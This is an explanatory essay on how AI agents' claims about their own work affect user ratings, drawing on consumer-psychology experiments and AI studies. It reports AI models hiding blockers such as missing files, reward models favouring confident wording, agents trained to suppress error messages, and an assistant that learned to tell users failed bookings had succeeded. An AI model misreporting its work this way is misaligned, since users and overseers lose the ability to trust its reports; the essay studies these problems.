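OpenAI tests its models for this kind of omission. In November 2026 it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of its tests of whether models behave as intended, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two of the tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the models' safety tests, has a section on what OpenAI calls "blocker deception". Such an omission misleads the user whether or not the model intends to deceive, although the name suggests intent.

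It is hard to say how often agents hide coding failures. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a news report that Astra was twice as likely to hide them, but doesn't identify the model used for comparison. If that model rarely hid failures, Astra's rate could still be low. When an agent says it has finished, Owen advises running the tests and reading the changes to check.

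OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The models can evidently report many of these obstacles when told to, so the problem is at least partly what they include by default. The same model may therefore give fuller reports in one product than in another, depending on the instructions each company adds.

These tests measure how complete an agent's report is, not how users rate it. Training can teach a model to claim success falsely, but a rise in omissions from one version to the next doesn't show that user ratings caused it. Neither OpenAI's tests nor any of the experiments below collected users' ratings of the same finished work while varying what the agent claimed to have done. Such a study may exist, but without one we have to infer the effect from research on related behaviour, mostly visible effort.

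### Showing customers the work

People can value a service more when they see it working for them, even if the result is the same. For *The Labor Illusion* (2011), Buell and Norton had 266 people search for the same trip on a simulated travel website. Most of them waited between 10 and 60 seconds, and everyone received the same list of flights. Some saw only a progress bar while they waited. Others also saw a changing list of the sites the service was supposedly searching, with fares appearing as it "found" them. Those who saw the list of sites gave the service an average score of 5.36 out of 7, compared with 4.96 from those who saw only the bar. Each person's score averaged their answers about the service's quality, whether they would use it, what they would pay, and whether other people would approve of it.

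In a second experiment, 118 people tried two such sites, one that gave instant results and one that made them wait. When the slower site showed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a one-minute wait. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after a minute.

The third experiment is the most relevant to agents because it separated showing work from announcing it. Before the search, some people briefly saw the message "We are preparing to search 100 sites" and a list of the sites, but didn't see the search in progress. The table gives the average value people placed on the service.

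| | Instant results | 30-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the work | 4.76 | 3.82 |
| Work announced beforehand | 4.97 | 4.49 |
| Work shown during the search | Not tested | 5.13 |

The announcement raised the score by 0.67 points when people had to wait, but made no clear difference when results were instant. It seems to have made an annoying wait more acceptable without making the service more attractive than an instant one. Showing the work raised the score by about twice as much.

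People who watched the search valued the service more than those who read the announcement and then waited, even though they thought it had searched fewer sites (an average of 28, compared with 53). Buell and Norton conclude that how much people value a service depends less on how much work they think it did than on whether they feel it made an effort for them, which makes them grateful. The answers fit that explanation, but they all came from the same survey, so someone who simply liked the site might have rated its effort, their gratitude and its value highly.

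An agent's claim that "I checked 100 sources" is more like the announcement than the live display, so we might expect a modest effect. But the website's message came before the search, while an agent's claim usually comes afterwards, when users can also take it as evidence that the result is right. That might make its effect larger, particularly on users who can't check the result.

In a fourth experiment, with 116 people, the service searched either 3 sites or 36. People noticed the difference, but it had no detectable effect on how much they valued the service. Displaying the search raised perceived value and satisfaction on average, although the gain was clear only for the longer search. If users of AI agents react similarly, a developer could raise ratings by adding an activity display without making the agent do any more work.

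Visible effort can also lower a rating when the result is plainly bad. Buell and Norton had 280 people use a simulated dating site that returned one match, with a photograph that other people had rated as attractive, average or unattractive. After a 15-second wait, people who had watched the site "work" and then received an unattractive match valued it at 2.47, compared with 3.23 for those who had seen only a progress bar. With an attractive match, the scores were 4.06 for those who had watched the site work and 3.05 for those who had seen the progress bar. A photograph takes a second to judge, but an error in an AI's work may stay hidden for months. Until someone finds it, the result looks good to the user, so visible effort may still raise the rating.

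The benefit of showing the work began to fade after about 30 seconds on the travel site and 15 seconds on the dating site, but many agents run for minutes or hours. A user who isn't watching doesn't see the work displayed, so the final report is their main evidence of effort.

Some AI products also display the model's reasoning before the answer, and users in *Watching AI Think* had mixed reactions to this. A display can also be useful. If it lists the files an agent actually opened, the photographer could notice that the bank statement isn't among them.

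### Asking questions before answering

An assistant can seem careful before it produces anything by asking what the user wants. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a night in New York. For half of the people, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received a prepared plan of about 200 words for each decision, and two of the three plans broke a written requirement the person had been given. In one case, the assistant asked whether the person wanted to install the lock themselves and followed the answer, but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the instructions required installation within one week.

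| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Usefulness of the plans, out of 7 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Average time spent reviewing a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Every difference in the table was statistically significant except the one in the plans' rated usefulness. People who had answered questions were more satisfied and checked less, but their trust in the assistant was not detectably higher. A developer who measured only satisfaction would have seen an improvement and missed the rise in accepted errors.

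The questions don't seem to have made people worse at telling correct plans from faulty ones. Without questions, people accepted correct plans 22 percentage points more often than faulty ones, and with questions the gap was 24 points. But with questions they accepted more plans of both kinds, which did harm here because the assistant was usually wrong, though it would help if the assistant were usually right.

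Some of the extra satisfaction was probably deserved. People who answered the questions received plans that matched their answers, while the others received options chosen at random, so Zheng and colleagues can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of a better fit. People were also more likely to accept a faulty plan when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%), but those were also the parts it had tailored. The lower need to double-check is harder to explain by fit alone, because it applied to the plans as a whole.

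The experiment shows how easily people can take an assistant's attention to their wishes as a sign that the rest of its work is in order. If the assistant asked the photographer which tax year the total should cover, the question would show some care, but it wouldn't show whether the total included row 47. Unlike a question, an agent's statement that it has checked something is a claim about finished work, and it gives people a more direct reason not to check again.

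### When work feels faster than it is

People can also misjudge how much an AI has helped them when they do much of the work themselves. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a randomised trial run by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In early 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on software projects they regularly contributed to. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Beforehand, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had made them 20% faster, according to the summary in *IACDM* (2026), a paper on methods for programming with AI. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

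The size of the slowdown is uncertain. METR's margin of error ran from 2% to 39% more time, and *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a re-analysis of the same data, gives a range from 0.2% less time to 41.6% more, which just includes no effect. But the 20% saving the programmers estimated is far outside both ranges, so they were almost certainly wrong.

The trial did not vary what the AI said about its work, so it can't show that the AI's claims caused the mistake. Expectations may be enough to explain it. The programmers' estimates afterwards were close to their predictions, which fits assimilation, and outside experts also predicted a speed-up. Each programmer also did each task only once, with or without AI, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Most people who rate an assistant can't make that comparison either.

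An estimate of time saved also doesn't measure satisfaction. Someone might enjoy working with an AI that makes the job slower but less tiring. When METR invited the original participants to a second trial, one replied that they would like to help, "but also I really like using AI!"

That enthusiasm made the second trial hard to interpret. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that more programmers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks for the same reason. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for programmers from the first trial, with a range from 38% less time to 9% more. For new recruits, it estimates a cut of 4%, with a range from 15% less time to 9% more. METR calls these data unreliable and thinks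 the true speed-up was probably larger, since the people and tasks that AI helps most were the most likely to be missing.

Newer models have improved further. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone in the pilot used AI, so it doesn't show how much time either model saves compared with working without AI. Still, the 2025 slowdown is a poor guide to current tools.

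There is less evidence on whether people still overestimate the benefit. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Seven people answered ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 result. At the time of the survey, METR knew of no study other than its 2025 trial that had compared people's estimates with measured times for the same work.

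## When does a promise of quality backfire?

The programmers in METR's trial never saw how long a task would have taken without AI, so nothing contradicted their belief that it had saved them time. Similarly, a broken promise can disappoint only the users who notice. Whether a promise lowers ratings therefore depends on how far it exceeds the result, whether users can check the work and care enough to do so, whether they find the shortfall before giving the rating, and whether they come back.

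A promise backfires if users rate the work lower than they would have after an accurate description. Anderson's experiment with exaggerated descriptions of a pen did not settle whether they lowered ratings in this way.

### Who notices the shortfall?

*When Do Customers Get What They Expect?* (Habel, Alavi and colleagues, 2016) argues that high expectations affect satisfaction in two opposite ways. They make a service seem better than it is, and they set a standard that the service may miss. The first effect should weaken when people are able and motivated to judge the service for themselves. Habel and colleagues tested this in three studies with more than 4,000 people.

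In the first, 327 cinema-goers rated their expectations before a film and their satisfaction afterwards. They also rated how well they notice when a product falls short, how motivated they generally are to evaluate things, and how attentively they had followed the film. The table shows roughly how many standard deviations satisfaction changed when expectations were one standard deviation higher.

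| | People scoring 1 out of 7 | People scoring 4 | People scoring 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to notice a shortfall | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.01 |
| Motivation to evaluate | 0.62 | 0.28 | −0.07 |
| Attention to the film | 0.53 | 0.17 | −0.17 |

High expectations went with clearly lower satisfaction only among people who had followed the film very closely. Among those with the most ability or motivation to evaluate, expectations made no clear difference. The large figures on the left are less certain than they look, because the average score for ability was 5.7 and hardly anyone can have scored near 1. Those figures extend a trend found among people who scored higher. At the average score, the effect was only about 0.13.

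In the second study, an experiment, 129 participants read reviews that either praised or criticised the competence of a restaurant's staff, then watched the same short video of a waitress serving two guests. Half had to count how often the guests made eye contact, which left them little attention for the service. Habel and colleagues told the other half to watch closely and gave them a pause to think. Good reviews made the service look better to the distracted viewers but not to the attentive ones.

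Good reviews also raised the standard the waitress had to meet, which seems to have mattered more in this experiment. Added together, the published coefficients imply that good reviews lowered satisfaction by about 0.7 points among attentive viewers and still lowered it by about 0.2 points among distracted ones, although the direct negative effect was only borderline significant.

In the third study, Habel and colleagues compared what 3,704 airline customers spent in the year before and the year after a flight. High expectations predicted faster growth in spending among customers who had put the least effort into judging the flight, but made no clear difference among the rest.

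ESMT Berlin's summary for managers, *When do customers get what they expect?*, recommends "under promise, over deliver" only where customers can easily tell whether the company kept its promise. The restaurant experiment supports that advice. The cinema and airline results support the weaker conclusion that a high promise stops helping once people look closely.

Asking people what they expect may make them look more closely. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Great Expectations Effect*, Ofir and Simonson found that customers had a worse experience if someone had first asked what they expected. Habel and colleagues asked every cinema-goer and airline customer they studied this question, so they may have underestimated how much high expectations help when nobody asks.

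Users of an AI assistant often have the ability to judge its work or the motivation to do so, but not both. A photographer who asks for help with a tax return badly wants it to be correct but can't easily see that a row is missing. Someone who asks for a birthday message can judge it at a glance but may not care enough to compare it with what the assistant promised. A promise is most likely to backfire with a user who has both, such as a programmer who runs the tests before accepting a change.

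### How many users have to check?

An illustrative model with invented numbers shows how ratings depend on both the size of a claim and the share of users who check it. Suppose an answer has a true quality of 60 out of 100, the assistant claims 60 + g, and an accurate claim earns a rating of 60. Until g reaches 20, assimilation raises ratings by 0.3 points for each point of g. Beyond that, users who check the answer notice the gap and take off 0.8 points for each further point, while users who don't check keep adding 0.3.

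| Claimed quality | Rating from users who check | Rating from the others | Average if 20% check | Average if 50% check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 80 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| 90 | 58 | 69 | 66.8 | 63.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 72 | 67.6 | 61 |

If c is the share of users who check, the average rating for any claim above 80 is

R = 66 + (g − 20)(0.3 − 1.1c)

Raising the claim above 80 increases the average rating only if the share of users who check (c) is below 0.3/1.1, or about 27%. Above that share, the best claim is 80. But a claim of 100 earns lower ratings than an accurate claim only if more than about 55% of users check. If the share is between about 27% and 55%, a developer who tested claims of 80 and 100 would conclude that exaggeration backfires, although both earn higher ratings than an accurate claim.

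The claim may also change how many people check. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people spent less time reviewing a plan if the assistant had asked them questions first, and an assurance of quality could have a similar effect. Suppose 35% of users would normally check, but a claim of 100 reassures some of them and only 20% do. The average rating is then 67.6 instead of 64.3, so the boldest claim now earns a higher average rating than the moderate one.

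Only users who find the shortfall before they rate count towards c. If 10% find it before rating and another 40% find it afterwards, a claim of 100 gets a recorded average of 69.8. If the same users rated the answer again after the 40% had found the shortfall, the average would be 61. Collecting ratings later would reveal some of this difference.

In the model, everyone who checks is equally able to spot the problem. The model covers only a single answer and excludes claims that understate the answer's quality.

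### When a confident claim turns out to be wrong

When a confident speaker makes an error, it can lead people to doubt their other claims too. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, studied how people judge witnesses who make mistakes. In an experiment that The Psychologist describes, people compared two witnesses to a car accident and at first believed the confident one more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

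The mistake had nothing to do with the accident, but it showed how far each witness's confidence could be trusted. A hesitant witness who turns out to be wrong has at least given a warning. In follow-up experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that credibility depended on how well a witness's confidence matched their accuracy, rather than on either alone. Similarly, a photographer who finds the problem in row 47 after reading "This is definitely the cause" might start to doubt the assistant's other repairs, including the correct ones.

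*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tracked this loss of trust over a series of answers from a simulated AI. Participants saw 60 questions, each with the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned whether the AI was right. The questions had made-up premises, so nobody could already know the answers. Normally the AI was right about 70% of the time and more confident when it was right. For one group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong, with confidence between 70% and 100%.

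Those five answers had a lasting effect. The group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents for people who saw only normal answers, and judged 78% of answers correctly instead of 89%. In a version that varied the number of confident errors, people who had seen five still bet less after the fortieth question (5.3 cents compared with 6.8). One error caused no clear drop, and seven or nine lowered bets no more than five did.

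Distrust also spread from one subject area to the other. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets on that subject fell by 0.94 cents and bets on the other fell by 0.53 cents.

Five wrong answers in a row might make anyone bet less, regardless of the stated confidence, but misleading confidence seems to lower bets too. Bets also fell, though by less, in another group that saw five correct answers with stated confidence of only 10% to 40%.

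The bets measured how sure people were that they could tell right answers from wrong ones, which is closer to trust than to satisfaction. The sessions lasted about seven minutes, and Dhuliawala and colleagues note that longer gaps between uses might soften the effect. Participants also learned after every answer whether it was right. Someone who never discovers an error has no reason to lose trust and may never lower a rating.

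### Users who come back

Sellers face a similar problem when they depend on repeat customers. In Kopalle and Lehmann's 2006 two-period model, customers first decide whether to try a product, based partly on its advertising, and later whether to buy it again, based partly on how satisfied they were.

Let C be the quality the company claims, Q the true quality, and w the weight customers give to the claim. The rest of their expectation comes from sources such as independent tests and the company's reputation, which the model assumes are accurate on average:

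E = wC + (1 − w)Q

Subtracting this from Q gives Q − E = −w(C − Q), so an exaggeration creates a shortfall of w times its size. Satisfaction depends on the true quality and on the gap between quality and expectation. Kopalle and Lehmann estimated this relationship from about 200 shoppers who imagined buying an unfamiliar brand of tyre. For a shopper of average sensitivity to disappointment, with quality in tens of thousands of miles and satisfaction from 1 to 7, the result was

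S = 3.40 + 0.34Q + 0.90(Q − E) − 0.15(Q − E)²

In the main example, the most profitable tyre lasts 37,500 miles on average, and the most profitable claim is 45,000 miles, an exaggeration of 20%. If customers give the claim half the weight, they expect 41,250 miles. The formula then gives a satisfaction of 4.3, compared with 4.7 after an accurate claim.

Exaggeration works in this example because it persuades more people to try the product. The model has no assimilation, so exaggeration can only lower satisfaction. That assumption fits the tyre study, in which shoppers learned exactly how many miles their tyres had lasted, so a claim could hardly change their view of the result. It fits an AI's work less well when users can't measure the result. In that case, exaggeration might attract users and also raise their ratings.

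Kopalle and Lehmann then changed one condition at a time to see how the most profitable claim moved.

| Condition | Exaggerate more when | Exaggerate less, or understate, when |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of profit | First purchases | Repeat purchases |
| Customers' reaction to a gap | Mild | Strong |
| Effect of experience on expectations | Slow | Fast |
| Weight customers give to the claim | Low | High |
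| Satisfaction regardless of quality | High | Low |

Under the model, companies should exaggerate less when customers believe them, because those customers take claims closer to face value and end up more disappointed. Sceptical customers discount the claims, so exaggeration disappoints them less. But when 111 business students chose mileage claims for a tyre, they did the reverse, claiming about 2,100 miles more if customers relied on advertising than if they relied on independent ratings. Consistent with the model, however, they promised less when repeat sales were the goal.

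The two periods correspond to different ways of collecting ratings for an AI. A visitor who votes once on a comparison site and leaves is voting in the first period, so any later disappointment doesn't affect that vote. Someone who pays each month for an assistant reaches the second period, when disappointment can affect both their future ratings and whether they keep subscribing.

Returning users also learn more from results than from promises. Kopalle and Lehmann's *The Effects of Advertised and Observed Quality on Expectations* (1995) found in two shopping experiments that observed quality changed people's expectations more than advertised quality did, and that people accepted bad news more readily than good. A photographer who has caught one faulty repair would probably give little weight to the next promise that "This file is free of errors." Under Kopalle and Lehmann's later model,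 the photographer would then also be less disappointed if that promise proved false.

### Low ratings with other causes

A low rating after an impressive introduction may look like disappointment but have another cause. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) studied customer-service chatbots with human names and faces, which can lead customers to expect more even without an explicit claim about quality.

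In one experiment, 197 people imagined that a new camera had arrived broken and discussed it with a scripted chatbot. The chatbot was either "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", which had a face and said "I", or "the Automated Customer Service Center". For half of the people, the story included delays and useless phone calls to make them angry. The angry participants gave Jamie 2.09 stars out of 5 and the automated centre 2.58. Those with the calmer story gave Jamie 3.44 and the automated centre 3.16, a difference that could be due to chance.

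Another experiment measured people's expectations before the chat. They expected Jamie to be more effective than the automated centre (5.50 compared with 4.94 out of 7), but afterwards rated the two about equally effective. The gap between expectation and experience was therefore larger for Jamie, and anger didn't clearly affect its size. But only angry people were less willing to buy from the company after dealing with Jamie, so disappointment alone was apparently not enough to lower people's opinion of the company. Crolic and colleagues argue that angry people are quicker to blame and punish, although their test didn't clearly show that disappointment mattered more for angry customers than for calm ones.

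When the chatbot fully answered angry customers' questions, they rated the company about the same whether or not the bot seemed human. A humanlike presentation lowered ratings when the help was inconclusive, which fits disappointment better than a simple dislike of humanlike bots.

Small talk can lower ratings even without a promise of quality. *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (Dharmaputri, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) showed people dialogues between a customer and an AI sales assistant, some of which included small talk from the assistant. In the first experiment, satisfaction was 4.91 out of 7 with small talk and 5.79 without it. In the second, it was 5.27 with small talk and 5.90 without. In a third, people could give the assistant up to 10 points that they believed were worth money, and they gave 5.40 with small talk and 6.03 without.

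Dharmaputri and colleagues attribute the drop to "expectancy violation", but they use the term differently from Crolic and colleagues. Dharmaputri's participants found the small talk unexpected and awkward, but nobody had promised them better service than they received. Developers who saw only the lower ratings might tone down the assistant's claims when they should have removed the small talk about the weather.

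In a fourth experiment, satisfaction was much higher when the small talk related to the purchase (4.92) than when it didn't (3.69). That experiment had no version without small talk, so it didn't test whether relevant small talk is better than none. The higher score is almost the same as the score for small talk in the first experiment, which suggests that relevant small talk may not be better than none.

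Friendliness can also raise satisfaction. In *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), people tried to find an embassy on a map with help from either a warm, encouraging chatbot or a brief, direct one. People were more satisfied with their communication with the friendly chatbot, and more of them found the embassy. The researchers had also set the friendly chatbot to repeat instructions when someone seemed confused, so it may simply have been more helpful. Its occasional remarks about nearby landmarks also suited the task. These participants talked with the chatbot themselves, whereas Dharmaputri and colleagues' participants read a conversation, and small talk may seem more awkward to an onlooker.

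### The cost of promising less

*Under-promise and Over-Deliver?* (Martin and Shelegia, 2021) uses an economic model to explain why a company might set low expectations. The model assumes that a good review becomes more likely the more a product's quality exceeds what its buyers expected. Later buyers see the review but not the price that shaped those expectations. If future sales matter enough, a company with a good product may therefore charge less at first, so that early buyers expect little and leave better reviews. Because the model assumes that low expectations improve reviews, it can't be evidence that they do.

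Promising too little also puts people off. In Kopalle and Lehmann's tyre example, with quality and price held fixed, a company that claims much lower quality than its tyres have loses customers in both periods.

| Claimed mileage (true average 37,500) | Chance of buying in the first period | Chance of buying in the second period | Profit when later sales count triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 25.3% | 41.5% | 7.60 |
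| 40,000 | 27.3% | 42.3% | 7.85 |
| 60,000 | 29.4% | 41.1% | 7.76 |

Buyers who see the 20,000-mile claim expect the least and are the most pleasantly surprised, but there are fewer of them, so fewer can buy again. The differences are small, and the estimates come from shoppers who had to buy, so the study didn't measure how many people a low claim would deter. Khadpe and colleagues, however, found that people were much less willing to try a bot described as a toddler or a teenager.

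Crolic and colleagues tested a modest chatbot introduction on 302 people who had read an angry customer's story. Half saw a warning that the situation might be too complex for the bot, ending with "please don't get your hopes too high".

| Rating of the company, out of 7 | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike chatbot | 3.90 | 4.32 |
| Plain automated centre | 4.63 | 4.25 |

The warning removed the disadvantage of seeming human, but it didn't raise the company's ratings overall. The plain service without a warning had the highest average. Lowering expectations seems to help most when something else has inflated them. The warning also reminded people that Jamie was "just a bot", so it may have worked partly by making Jamie seem less human.

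People who have already opened an assistant may use it despite a modest greeting, but they can still ignore a good answer if it expresses too much doubt. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' game, people who had seen only normal answers went on to earn 5.2 cents per question, compared with 4.2 for those who had seen five correct answers given with low confidence and 4.0 for those who had seen five confident errors. Underconfidence reduced trust less than overconfidence did, but it reduced earnings almost as much.

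## What happens when a model is trained on ratings it can influence?

How boldly a language model describes its own work depends largely on its training, part of which rewards whatever earned high ratings in the past. If confident wording raises ratings even slightly, training can make it much more common without anyone at the model's developer choosing it. By contrast, a company decides how boldly to advertise and can change its mind when customers complain.

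### How a small bonus grows

The average rating of answer a with self-presentation s can be split into two parts:

R(a, s) = q(a) + c(s)

Here q(a) is the part of the rating earned by the help, including any useful warning, and c(s) is the contamination. Adding the two parts is a simplification, since a boast probably raises the rating more when users can't check the answer.

When people choose between two answers, developers usually assume that the result depends on the difference between the ratings. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

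P(first answer chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

R₁ − R₂ = (q₁ − q₂) + (c₁ − c₂)

The reward model learns from data that record only which answer won, not whether it won on quality or wording. Its scores therefore come to include the effect of wording (c) as well as quality (q). Suppose two answers are equally good, but a confident claim gives one of them a bonus of 0.06 in the reward model's units, not in stars. People will then choose that answer 51.5% of the time. A developer reading through the choices would hardly notice this preference.

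Training the assistant to earn high scores without any restraint can produce strange text that happens to score well, so the usual method subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then maximises

average score − β × drift

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The model that does best on this objective follows a simple rule:

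new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same relation in reverse for a related training method, calculating a response's reward from how much its probability has changed.

If two responses are equally good but one has a bonus of 0.06, the rule multiplies the odds of that response against the other by e^(0.06/β). With β at 0.05, the factor is e^1.2, or about 3.3. If the original model makes a confident claim in 20% of its answers (odds of 0.25), training raises the share to about 45% (odds of 0.83). A weaker penalty, meaning a smaller β, makes the change larger.

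| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers with the claim, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 31% |
| 0.05 | 3.3 | 45% |
| 0.02 | 20 | 83% |

A confident claim can become more common even when it makes answers worse. If it replaces a useful warning that would have added 0.04 to the rating, its net advantage is still 0.02, and with β at 0.05 its share rises to 27%.

The same arithmetic applies to hedging. If people rate hedged answers 0.06 lower and don't reward emphasis, training cuts the share of hedged answers from 20% to 7%. Repeated training enlarges both effects. If the developer starts each round from the latest model and the bonus stays the same, the share of answers with the confident claim rises from 20% to 45%, then 73%, then 90%.

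These figures are invented and describe where training would end if it reached the optimum. In practice, developers stop sooner, and reward models make errors of their own.

### Overclaiming without intent

The model doesn't need to want a high rating or understand why confident wording earns one. Its wording varies from one answer to the next, and training makes the higher-scoring versions more likely. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues on these grounds that confident fabrication is a product of the reward and not an attempt to deceive. Raters often notice errors and mark them down, however, so truth does affect q. The paper's description of a reward "where truth carries no gradient" is therefore too strong, and applies only when raters can't tell whether the answer is right.

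Competition can have a similar effect on people. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) had participants guess strangers' weights from photographs and buy advice from other participants. Buyers favoured confident advisers, and competing for buyers made the advisers more overconfident. The advisers could work out what buyers wanted and adjust on purpose, whereas training can change a model's behaviour without any such insight. But in both cases, the preferences of the people receiving the advice shaped how sure it sounded, and the advice did not have to improve.

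### What reward models score highly

The arithmetic matters only if reward models learn to score confident answers higher. Leng and colleagues tested this by adding a line such as "Confidence: 9" to answers from a standard set of comparisons. One copy of each answer got a number between 7 and 10, and another copy got a number between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether people had preferred that answer or rejected it. When the rejected answer got the high number and the preferred answer got the low one, the reward models chose the rejected answer much more often than before.

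The comparison doesn't include answers without a confidence score, so it can't separate a reward for high confidence from a penalty for low confidence. The reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested gave lower scores to emphasis as well as doubt. Also, few answers in ordinary training data end with a score out of ten, and a reward model may respond to one in ways that don't carry over to normal prose.

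Leng and colleagues then tried two corrections to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF. In one, called PPO-M, they train the reward model further on answers with random confidence numbers attached, so that it learns to give answers people preferred a higher score when the stated confidence is high, and answers people rejected a higher score when it is low.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. It removes the confidence number, scores the bare answer, and compares the result with a running average of recent scores:

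adjusted score = score + 2 × (score − average) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

An answer given with 90% confidence gains 0.8 points if it is one point above average and loses 0.8 points if it is one point below, so stating high confidence no longer raises the score of every answer.

The table shows the calibration error of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that answered without writing out its reasoning. The error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

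| Test | Before RLHF | Standard PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Both corrections helped, and neither reduced accuracy much. But RLHF did not consistently worsen calibration even without them. Standard PPO lowered the Llama model's calibration error on four of the six tests, while for a second model, Mistral 7B, it raised the error on five of six, mostly by very little. The Llama model's error fell partly because training also made it more accurate. Its score on CommonsenseQA rose from 72% to 76%, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy for a model that always sounds sure.

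The corrections made the models sound less sure overall, but did not reliably help users tell right answers from wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, the chance that a right answer came with higher stated confidence than a wrong one was 0.58 after standard PPO, 0.56 after PPO-M and 0.58 after PPO-C. PPO-C also uses the reward model's score as a stand-in for correctness, so a convincing wrong answer still earns extra reward for stating high confidence.

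More recent reward models have the same weakness when confidence is expressed in ordinary language. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the top model on RewardBench 2, a leading reward-model benchmark. It compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". When both answers were wrong, all five scored the direct one higher, although the hedged one would have done less harm. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

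Fein and colleagues also checked whether each reward model favoured the label "high confidence" on questions it got right and "low confidence" on questions it got wrong. The highest correlation among the five models was only 0.35. Deleting the internal signals associated with the labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model, but at the same strength cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the benchmark's top model. A weaker deletion left the top model's correlation unchanged. Stated confidence carries some information, and a correction that removes all of it can do harm. The study tested only reward models, so it doesn't show how much of the bias a trained assistant would inherit.

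### When evaluators can't see the work

The size of the problem depends on how much of the work evaluators see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this mathematically. Let G be the true value of what an agent did and G_obs the value that the evaluator infers from the part they can see. The evaluator's overestimate is

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

An agent shows "deceptive inflation" relative to a reference agent if it looks better to evaluators and they overestimate it more on average. The definition does not depend on what the agent intends.

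In one example, an agent has to install graphics software by typing commands, and the evaluator reads a log of the output. The agent can suppress error messages by adding a few characters to a command. If the installation then fails, the evaluator sees no message and must guess whether the agent skipped the step or hid a failure. An evaluator who rarely suspects a hidden failure will rate this log above one that shows an error, so training will teach the agent to suppress error messages.

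Too much suspicion causes a different failure. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and an evaluator who distrusts silence leads the agent to print a long log that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the agent gives up some real value so that evaluators won't underrate it. They prove that when the agent that looks best is not the best agent, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

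Lang and colleagues also leave out the case closest to an assistant's report, in which evaluators see the agent's own account of what happened. They assume that evaluators see traces of events instead, and mention an AI that falsely assures people their investments are growing as a further problem. An agent that can write "installation successful" can make itself look good more easily than one that can only hide a log entry.

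Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings they could influence. In one experiment, the assistant started as a Llama 3 model with ordinary safety training. Simulated users asked it to make bookings, such as flights, but the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant could see. Another language model played the users and tended to give negative feedback when the assistant admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training on the best- and worst-rated conversations, the assistant was telling users that their bookings had succeeded.

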